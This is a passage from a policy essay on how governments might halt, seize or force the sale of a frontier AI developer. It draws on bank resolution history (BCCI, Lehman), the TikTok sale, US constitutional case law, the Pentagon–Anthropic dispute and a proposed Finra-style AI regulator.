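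American prosecutors also helped the liquidators. Under a plea agreement, the prosecutors seized BCCI assets that eventually brought in more than $1.2 billion. They sent most of the money to the liquidators, who in return helped them find the assets.

Creditors received their first payment, 24.5% of what BCCI owed them, in December 1996, more than five years after the bank closed. By the fifth payment they had received 81%, or $6.2 billion, according to Cayman Compass' *BCCI liquidators announce fifth dividend*. The last liquidations ended in 2013, 22 years after the bank closed.

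A scramble for an AI developer's assets would do a different kind of damage. Every dollar that New York kept for local creditors was lost to creditors elsewhere, but a government that seized a data centre could get a complete copy of the model weights without taking anything from other governments. If several governments did so, each would hold a copy of a dangerous model, with its own security and its own ideas about how to use it.

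### Lehman Brothers

The regulators who closed BCCI had about two weeks to prepare. The American investment bank Lehman Brothers hired bankruptcy lawyers only five days before it filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, partly because its managers feared that planning for bankruptcy would bring it on. Fleming and Sarkar, in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, count 209 subsidiaries in 21 countries and say that the insolvency laws of more than 80 jurisdictions applied to the parts outside the United States. Creditors claimed about $1.2 trillion. By one estimate, the abruptness of the filing destroyed as much as $75 billion of value, although others think the losses on derivatives, which make up a large part of that sum, were much smaller than estimated.

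Administrators from the accounting firm PwC took over Lehman's main London company. They borrowed $100 million from a hedge fund to pay key staff and keep operations running, according to IFR's *How Lehman was carved up, and hedge funds won big*. The London company and its American sister firm had about $38 billion in claims between them and did not reach even an agreement in principle until October 2012, according to Global Insolvency's *Lehman claims update* (2012). Ordinary creditors in London received their first payment, 25.2% of their claims, late that year.

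Grant, Kelly and colleagues (2025) report in *LBIE Final Report October 2025* that the London company's creditors received everything they were owed, with interest, and that clients got back more than £23 billion of their own money and securities. The administration ended on 8 October 2025, 17 years after it began. PwC had earned £1 billion from it, and lawyers another £489 million, according to The Spokesman-Review.

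Even a solvent part of an international group can be stuck for years if it depends on another part that has stopped working. An AI developer's foreign subsidiary might have local staff and customers but rely on headquarters for cash, engineers and the keys that decrypt the weights. Officials who took over only that subsidiary could hold its contracts but have no way to provide the service.

### What bank regulators built afterwards

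The Basel Committee's *Report and recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2009) concluded that countries had designed their rules for failing banks mainly to handle domestic failures and limit losses at home. The Financial Stability Board responded in October 2011 with the Key Attributes, a list of twelve features that every country's system for failing financial firms should have, covering matters such as officials' powers, funding and cooperation across borders. G20 leaders endorsed the list a month later. It is a standard, not a treaty, so each country has to write it into its own law.

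Each of the world's most important financial firms has a crisis management group, in which officials from its home country and main host countries prepare for its possible failure. Smaller banks do not need one. Better Regulation's *Crisis Management Groups (CMGs)* (2024) lists the members as supervisors, central banks, resolution authorities, finance ministries and the bodies that run deposit insurance. The authorities also sign an agreement for each firm that includes a "presumption in favour of cooperation" if the firm fails.

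Even governments willing to help a foreign regulator need their courts to cooperate. If Swiss officials cancel a bank's bonds, for example, a New York court may have to decide whether bonds issued under New York law are still valid. According to PwC's *FSB Principles and Guidance for Cross-border Effectiveness of Resolution Actions*, the FSB recommends that countries pass laws recognising foreign officials' actions and that, in the meantime, firms put recognition into their contracts. Eighteen large banks did this for derivatives in 2014, when they agreed not to cancel trades with one another immediately if a foreign regulator stepped in.

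The failures of March 2023 tested only part of this system. Silicon Valley Bank was too small to have a crisis management group. Its British business had become a separate company the year before, so the Bank of England could sell it to HSBC for £1 over a weekend without waiting for the FDIC. Credit Suisse did have a group, and American and British officials had spent years preparing with the Swiss. But the Swiss arranged a sale to UBS instead of using their plan, so no foreign court had to recognise a Swiss resolution. The FSB later praised the cooperation but warned that converting Credit Suisse's bonds into shares could have conflicted with American securities law.

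### When a host country objects to a halt

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented American developer, rents nine data centre sites, three of which are in Ireland, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. Each of these three has a copy of L4, Larkfield's main model. An American regulator finds that L4 can help people make pathogens and orders Larkfield to switch it off everywhere. The Emirati government objects because its hospitals use L4 and it doubts the evidence.

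The regulator can punish Larkfield's managers if they don't send the shutdown command, but the owner of the building is subject to Emirati law, and Emirati officials could take over the servers. Whether they could then keep L4 running depends on how Larkfield chose to protect the weights before the dispute. If the weights are unencrypted, the officials have the model. If the servers received a decryption key once, at startup, the officials can keep L4 running as long as they never turn the servers off. If the chips keep the weights encrypted and have to fetch a new key from headquarters every few hours, Larkfield can stop L4 by not sending one.

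Host governments have good reason to dislike that last design, because it lets Washington shut off AI that their hospitals use. This worry became concrete in June 2026, when an order against Anthropic cut off two models worldwide. HSF Kramer concluded that the order raised real doubts about whether businesses outside the United States should rely on American AI at all. If host governments responded by insisting on local copies and local keys, the next halt would be much harder to enforce, even if the evidence for it were excellent.

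A crisis management group for each large developer could ease this conflict. Its members could agree in advance which dangers would justify a worldwide halt, how quickly they would share the evidence, and how long essential customers in each country would have to switch. Larkfield's home and host governments would all have to be members. When supervisors set up a small group to share information about BCCI, countries outside it came to feel that their exclusion had added to their residents' losses. Sharing the evidence would be the hardest matter to settle, because a test that proves L4 can help make a pathogen also reveals part of how to make it. Members could let a few cleared scientists from each country see the evidence.

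### When a host country orders the halt

Suppose the European Commission requests under the AI Act that Larkfield withdraw L4, and the American government thinks the request is protectionist. The Commission can fine Larkfield and put pressure on its European customers and its data centre in Ireland, but it cannot stop L4 from running in Texas.

Larkfield would probably withdraw L4 only in Europe. A developer can use internet addresses to tell roughly where its users are, as OpenAI did when it blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, and this is much easier than checking their nationality. A regional withdrawal works well when a model harms the people who use it, for example by giving dangerous medical advice, but it does little to stop someone elsewhere from using L4 to attack a European hospital's computers.

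American courts generally won't enforce a foreign government's fines, so the Commission could collect only from what Larkfield owns or earns in Europe. The US government might also retaliate. After the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business, President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs. A smaller country acting alone would have even less leverage.

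Bankruptcy law has a better arrangement for cooperation across borders. Since 2005, Chapter 15 of the US Bankruptcy Code has let a foreign company's liquidators ask American courts for help, and Lehman's foreign representatives used it. A judge can refuse a request that is "manifestly contrary" to American public policy. Chapter 15 covers insolvency, not safety orders, but Congress could pass a similar law for AI. Under such a law, an American court might enforce a foreign halt order if the foreign regulator had published its reasons, given the company a hearing and acted on a danger that American law also recognises. These conditions would exclude orders based on political content, the main risk of recognising orders from governments that censor speech.

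### When the developer leaves first

A developer that expects an order might try to move beyond its reach. The bank BCCI is a partial precedent. In 1990 investors in Abu Dhabi took control of it, and decision-making moved there from London. The Abu Dhabi authorities were holding its former chief executive, who gave no evidence to the official British inquiry. Six planeloads of BCCI's records left Abu Dhabi only after the United States resolved civil and criminal charges against the emirate's rulers.

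Larkfield could move faster, because its engineers could send L4 to another continent in under half an hour and its researchers could follow on the next flight. In 2025 the AI start-up Manus moved its headquarters and key staff from China to Singapore, and that December Meta agreed to buy it. China's commerce ministry then began examining whether the deal had broken Chinese export rules, so moving to Singapore did not put the company beyond the Chinese government's influence.

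The United States can also restrict the work Americans do abroad. In October 2022 it barred them from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence, and some American engineers at Chinese chip companies stopped work within days. But many AI researchers are foreign nationals, and a similar rule could not stop them from working in their own countries.

Computing power would be the hardest thing for Larkfield to replace, because serving its customers or training a successor model takes thousands of chips. Most of those chips belong to companies that are American or need American export licences. A developer that fled abroad could therefore keep its model, but it probably could not keep its business running unless a country with large data centres accepted it.

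A bankruptcy trustee can often recover payments that a company made in the 90 days before it filed, but a similar rule would be of little use for model weights, because getting one copy back doesn't prove that there are no others. The law would have to apply before the weights leave the country. For example, it could require developers to give the regulator 30 days' notice before sending a frontier model's weights abroad, so that the regulator has time to object.

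### The forced sale of TikTok

TikTok is the best evidence of what happens when two governments claim power over the same software. In April 2024 Congress gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell the American business. App stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok after that date faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, and TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day. President Trump then postponed enforcement several times.

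The main obstacle to selling TikTok's American business was the algorithm that chooses which videos people see. When Trump first tried to force a sale in 2020, China added this kind of technology to its list of restricted exports, so ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to sell it. Under the deal that closed in January 2026, Oracle and two investment firms each took 15% of a new American company, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. Instead of buying the algorithm, the new company licenses it from ByteDance and retrains it on American users' data. Critics argue that the licence violates the law's ban on continued cooperation with ByteDance on running the algorithm.

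The United States could shut TikTok down at home quickly, because American companies supplied the app and the servers. Forcing its owner, ByteDance, to hand over the technology was much harder. It took 21 months, and ByteDance still has the original algorithm. An AI developer's home government could also obstruct a forced sale by blocking the transfer of the model's weights. For example, if the European Union ordered Larkfield to sell its European business to a safer owner, the Commerce Department could refuse a licence to export L4. Even if the sale went through, Larkfield would keep its own copy.

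TikTok's supporters also had political influence, and enforcement of the law depended on one president. A halt that relies on app stores or cloud companies fails if officials tell those companies that nobody will enforce it.

### International agreements

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call gives nobody the power to halt a model. The alerts could still be useful, since the regulators who closed BCCI could act on the same day only because they had shared information. But an alert sent to the French and Canadian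 governments would not oblige the US government, which has the most power over OpenAI and Anthropic, to act.

The most detailed proposal for an international halt, by Scher and colleagues, goes much further. The United States and China would lead a council that could later admit other countries. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, move existing chips to monitored sites and track new ones. Countries that refused to join could face export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and members would disrupt a dangerous project if other measures failed.

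Such an agreement could enforce a halt, at least against projects that need many chips. Research would be harder to police because it needs only people and modest computers, so Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. They concede that the political will does not yet exist, and that the plan would give up America's lead, could leak secrets to inspectors and creates some risk of authoritarian abuse. Their plan is also meant to stop every developer, whereas a government dealing with one company that broke its rules needs something closer to a bank's crisis management group, which would be much easier to negotiate.

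### What if rivals abroad carry on?

The most common objection to halting a developer is that its foreign competitors will keep working. The halted company's customers may also move to them. If Larkfield's Japanese customers replaced L4 with a Chinese open-weight model, they might have weaker safeguards, and no regulator could withdraw that model. A halt can also hurt cyber defenders. During the June order, organisations that used Anthropic's Mythos 5 to find and fix software flaws lost access to it for two weeks.

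The effect on the American lead over China depends on how many developers stop and for how long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An 18-day halt, like the one in June, would use up about a tenth of that lead even if every American developer stopped. If only Larkfield stopped, the country would lose no more than Larkfield's advantage over the next American developer. A seven-year cap, like the one on Wells Fargo's assets, would ruin Larkfield but leave the other American developers free to compete.

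The value of a halt also depends on the reason for it. If Larkfield's security is so poor that a foreign government could steal L5, its unreleased model, halting work until engineers fix the problem protects the national lead. If the danger lies in an ability that every developer will soon have, a halt delays it by only a few months. That delay could still be very useful if software companies used it to fix the flaws that L5 can find, but much less useful if everyone waited.

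China regulates its developers too, but its binding rules mostly concern content and security, not catastrophic risks. Zhang and colleagues note in their study of Chinese emergency planning that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised in December 2024 to assess their models for safety before release, but those promises are voluntary. These measures are better evidence that China might negotiate than that it would stop a Chinese developer with Larkfield's fault.

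Bank regulators faced the same objection in the 1980s, and it helped to produce an international agreement. American and British banks complained that stricter capital rules would hand business to Japanese rivals. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint standard, which put pressure on foreign banks that wanted to operate in New York and London. Japan and the other main financial centres agreed to common rules in Basel in July 1988. The same approach would be harder with AI, because Chinese developers need American customers less than Japanese banks needed New York. The United States' strongest leverage is probably the chips that Chinese developers want to buy, and Congress is now moving to restrict those sales further.

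## Courts, compensation and political abuse

An American AI developer would almost certainly challenge a government halt or seizure in court under the US Constitution. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property "without due process of law", or to take private property for public use without "just compensation". The First Amendment protects speech. All three protections cover companies as well as people.

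### Can officials act before a hearing?

Due process usually requires officials to tell a company what they plan to do, and hear its side, before they act. The Supreme Court has long made an exception for emergencies. In 1908 it let Chicago's inspectors destroy food they judged rotten without first holding a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards.

The leading case on banks began in 1946, when a federal regulator put a conservator in charge of the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association in California. The regulator alleged that the managers were unfit and ran the association unsafely, and offered a hearing only after the takeover. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947) the Supreme Court called this "a drastic procedure" but upheld it. The Court reasoned that a bank might lose its customers' confidence during an investigation, and that regulators had almost always taken control before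 a hearing for that reason. It added that the association could not accept a federal charter and then attack its conditions.

Neither reason fits an AI developer well, since it has no federal charter and can usually survive a public investigation. But officials would have another reason to act without warning, because Larkfield, the invented developer, could copy its unreleased model L5 if warned. Courts already accept a similar argument when the government freezes the money of suspected terrorist groups, which could otherwise move it first.

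*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is a closer match because it concerned physical danger. A 1977 law told federal officials to stop a strip mine at once if an inspection showed that it put the public in immediate danger or threatened serious environmental harm. Mining companies argued that they deserved a hearing first, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Its reasoning, which did not depend on a charter, was that the law set a specific standard and gave companies a quick way to object. A company could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and an order lapsed after 30 days unless officials had held a hearing.

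*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) concerned how strong the evidence must be for a regulator to act before holding a hearing. A federal grand jury had indicted James Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank, on charges of making false statements to the FDIC. The FDIC suspended him without a hearing, under a law that could leave him waiting 90 days for a decision. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the suspension, partly because the grand jury, which was independent of the FDIC, had already found probable cause.

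These decisions suggest that an order to switch off a dangerous model could take effect before any hearing, provided that Congress set a specific standard, officials had real evidence and a hearing followed quickly. Seizing the whole company would be harder to defend. If Larkfield had hidden test results a year ago and had since repaired the model, there would be no emergency, and a judge would probably expect officials to hear the company first. If Larkfield was running L5 in defiance of an order and had locked out the inspectors, officials would have a much better case for acting at once.

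Officials must give reasons even when they cite national security. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that the government should have shown Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell its wind farm projects near a US Navy site. In August 2026 the same court applied this principle to Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Unless the government can show a particular need for urgency, it must notify the company, disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company reply. The June letter to Anthropic gave no reasons, so it would have been open to challenge on this ground.

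### Seizure without a law

All three of those Supreme Court cases involved a statute that allowed officials to act first, but President Truman had no such statute in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April of that year, during the Korean War, he ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills a few hours before a strike was due to begin. The Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so, noting that Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. The mills went back to their owners, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

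Truman could have used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which then allowed the government to requisition property, but his lawyers called its procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The act now mainly lets the President put government orders ahead of other customers' and allocate supplies, so it is a poor basis for taking over an AI developer.

*Youngstown* would therefore probably stop a president who simply announced the seizure of Larkfield, but its protection is narrow. Anthropic relied on it in 2026 to challenge an order telling every federal agency to stop using its products. The company lost that claim, although it won on nearly everything else. Presidents can also usually find some statute to cite, as the Commerce Department did in June. The dispute is then about what the statute means, and the Supreme Court has held that exceeding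 a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution.

### Who pays for a seized company?

The government can take property for public use and pay afterwards. The owner normally sues for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, so a takings claim would not prevent a seizure but could make it very expensive.

Owners of seized banks have generally lost claims for compensation. In *California Housing Securities v. United States* (1992), the owner of a failed savings association argued that federal officials had physically occupied the association's property. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases, held that the association never had a right to keep regulators out, because it had chosen a business in which they could take control. In *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994), the same court rejected a claim over a New York bank that the Comptroller of the Currency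 had closed in 1985. It held that the owners had knowingly entered a heavily regulated industry and could not have expected compensation.

Larkfield's owners could answer that they entered an industry with hardly any regulation. A better comparison for their case is *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951). The government took over a coal mine in 1943 to prevent a wartime strike and ran it for several months. The Supreme Court found a taking and made the government pay for operating losses that its own wage decision had caused. Coal mining was regulated too, but mine owners had not agreed to a takeover as a condition of operating.

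If a court priced a six-month seizure of Larkfield like a lease, at 8% a year on a company worth $100 billion, the government would owe about $4 billion, plus compensation for any lasting damage to the business. A valid stop order should reduce that bill, since a model that nobody may lawfully use is worth much less.

Congress could strengthen the government's defence against compensation claims by requiring a licence that listed the grounds for receivership, but two Supreme Court decisions suggest different answers about how much this would help. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker had to give the government its secret test data to register its products. The Court held that the company had no claim over data it submitted after a 1978 law had explained how officials could use them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that by choosing to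 sell raisins, growers had accepted a requirement to hand over part of their crop. The Court disagreed, because selling one's own produce is not a special government benefit.

A developer would compare its model to an ordinary product such as raisins, and officials would compare it to pesticides, which the government may keep off the market because they are dangerous. The officials have the better argument for new models that need approval for safety reasons. Their case is weakest for models that a developer trained before the licensing law existed, since its investors had no warning. A licence would look more like a fair exchange if it came with something valuable, such as access to the government's classified information on hackers.

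Compensation is a smaller problem for a stop order, because the company keeps its property. Courts usually weigh the owner's loss, what investors could reasonably have expected and the purpose of the rule. Owners can be denied compensation even when officials order their property destroyed. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia require owners to cut down cedar trees that carried a disease fatal to nearby apple crops, without paying for the trees' value. An order to delete a model that could help make pathogens would resemble that case if the danger were as well established as the danger from the tree disease.

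### Orders against what a model says

A developer could also argue that an order against its model censors speech. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at an early stage of the case that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

If a developer challenged a halt order under the First Amendment, the reason for the order would probably matter more than whether a model's output counts as speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent New York from closing an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, since the closure had nothing to do with the books. By the same reasoning, officials could halt a model whose agents had broken into other companies' computers, even though the halt would also stop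 it from writing essays.

An order based on what a model tells people is riskier. In March 1979 a judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar information. The ruling gives some support for blocking weapons instructions, but it came from one trial judge and no higher court confirmed it. Requiring a model to refuse a narrow class of requests, such as how to make a particular pathogen more contagious, would be legally safer than switching off the whole model over its answers.

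The greatest worry is political control over what models say. President Trump has issued an executive order against "woke AI", and the Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers before allowing its release. The First Amendment would almost certainly forbid such a demand, but a developer that wanted its next model approved might comply without telling anyone.

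### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract worth up to $200 million, which the company received in July 2025. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

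Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the same day that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that he had no authority for an order that broad. The formal label followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo written the day before. On 4 March the memo's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

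The Pentagon had used two procurement statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures that month, writing in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that they "would cripple Anthropic". She ruled for the company in August. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the label imposed under the other statute, and upheld it 2–1 in September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning.

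| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No. Her statute covers an "adversary" that might sabotage a system | Yes. Its statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, whatever the motive |
| Did the Pentagon have to hear the company first? | Yes, because nothing was urgent | No, because the need for speed allowed a hearing afterwards |
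| Did the Pentagon punish the company for its speech? | Yes, for criticising the government in public | No. It acted because the company refused a contract term |

The different statutes explain the disagreement over the label, but the other two disagreements concern nearly the same events. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, says the majority took "manipulate" to mean only skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as being about deliberate subversion by deception. On the majority's reading, almost any supplier that openly enforces limits on its product could be a risk.

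Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which sides with the Pentagon, makes the best case for the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy elsewhere, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon could do, but a poor reason to threaten the supplier's other customers.

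On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed three similar rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

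The supply-chain label did not stop Anthropic from selling to the public, but officials had used a law against sabotage on a company that had broken no safety rule and was insisting on two safety limits of its own. If Hegseth could have threatened on 24 February to replace its managers, the company might have given in. The dispute also made later decisions harder to trust. Rozenshtein recounts that Hegseth publicly celebrated when Commerce acted against Anthropic's models in June.

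### Would it be better to have no such power?

Supporters of a shutdown power reply that courts may be too slow. They also argue, as the blogger thezvi did about the 2024 model bill, that a government without a clear law will act anyway. The June order is good evidence for that. The Center for American Progress calls the present system dangerous but accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument days before the June order, but asked for protection against "political favoritism".

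The steel case also supports faster procedures. If the lawful procedure is too slow for an emergency, officials will be tempted to bypass it, as Truman did, so a law that takes weeks to use might not restrain them.

But the supply-chain statutes already had definitions and required findings, and they did not prevent the dispute. A new law would reduce abuse only if it were narrower than the older ones and replaced them for this purpose. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause is a start, but a government that wanted to retaliate against a developer could still use the older laws by citing a purpose other than catastrophic risk. Congress could make that harder by forbidding officials to use procurement, export or emergency production laws to punish a developer for its safety limits or public statements.

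### Do the safeguards work?

The usual first suggestion is to write triggers into the law. Mehta proposes tightening controls when a model crosses a danger threshold that regulators declared in advance. The Pentagon could not have used a trigger tied to a named test, because its complaint was about a contract, but it could use one built on a broad verb such as "manipulate". However, a new kind of danger may not match any precise trigger. The law could add a general emergency ground, with a much shorter time limit and a requirement to publish the reasons.

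A separate technical body could catch factual mistakes. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The company showed that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government stopped pressing the argument. A few engineers could have settled the question quickly. Mehta would give technical evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and legal intake to BIS, but both belong to the Commerce Department, so one cabinet secretary could pressure both. In *Mallen*, by contrast, the grand jury was independent of the FDIC. A panel of scientists from national laboratories and universities, with fixed terms and a duty to publish dissents, would come closer to that independence. In an emergency the panel might have only hours, so it should first answer one narrow question, such as whether the model can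 do what officials say it can.

Expiry dates force officials to justify an order again. The supply-chain label had no end date, and neither did the June letter. Under the mining law in *Hodel*, an order lapsed after 30 days if no hearing had been held. Expiry does little for a company whose customers leave in the first two weeks, and officials can renew an order repeatedly. Each renewal should therefore require stronger evidence than the last, since officials will have had more time to collect it.

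Courts have been slow even in expedited cases. Judge Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures 17 days after the lawsuit was filed, and the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule on a case it had fast-tracked. A fixed deadline, like the ten days a bank has to challenge an emergency order, would help the company only if the judge examined the evidence closely. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A shutdown law should tell judges to examine the technical findings themselves, and not merely ask whether the official mentioned national security. If a judge missed the deadline, a first order could stand, but a renewal should lapse.

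Reports to Congress took little effort and had little effect in this dispute. One of the supply-chain statutes requires the Secretary to notify congressional committees and to find that nothing less intrusive would work. Hegseth sent the letters, but they did not describe any alternatives he had considered, and the label took effect anyway. Reports may matter more once Democrats run Congress and can summon officials to explain them. The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override an order. Since 1983, when the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, Congress has been able to do that only by passing a law, which the President can veto. A more effective rule would make any order lapse after, say, 90 days unless Congress voted to extend it.

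### A Finra for AI

The most ambitious safeguard is to take decisions away from politicians. Under a Trump administration plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop, a Finra-style regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The plan resembles a proposal from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded standards body with a board of technical experts. Claims Journal reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both praised Hassabis's proposal, but that Bessent's plan left undecided how the regulator would be funded and which tests it would run.

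*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) offers the most detailed version. Every company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join a private, non-profit body that wrote and enforced the industry's safety rules, including rules for models used only inside a company. Its board would have two or three more independent governors than industry ones, similar to Finra's, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A charge on computing providers would fund the body and help it pay engineers around $1 million a year. A government agency would approve its rules, and a developer could appeal its decisions to the board, then the agency, then a federal court.

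The private structure is meant to protect the regulator from the White House. Thomas notes that the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the President remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a new agency would follow the politics of the sitting President. Only the private body's own board could remove its members.

That protection would be weakest when someone wanted to shut a developer down. The Constitution limits how much government power a private body can use by itself. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit temporarily stopped Finra from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI equivalent of Finra would probably need official approval before it could halt a company. Thomas would in any case leave suspensions and large fines mainly to the government agency, whose head the President could dismiss. The private body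 could still make a political shutdown more awkward, because its examiners would have their own evidence about the model, and an official who ignored it would have to explain why to a judge.

The other worry is that developers could control the body that regulates them. Finra supervises thousands of firms, but an AI body would have only a few large members with close business ties. Thomas would have members elect the industry's governors, so that no company owned a seat, and would require a majority of both the industry and the independent governors to approve each new independent governor. The approval rule would keep out cranks and political appointees, but it would also let developers reject anyone likely to vote to close them. A nominating committee with no industry members, whose choices took effect unless the government agency objected, would reduce that risk but give politicians more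 influence over the board.
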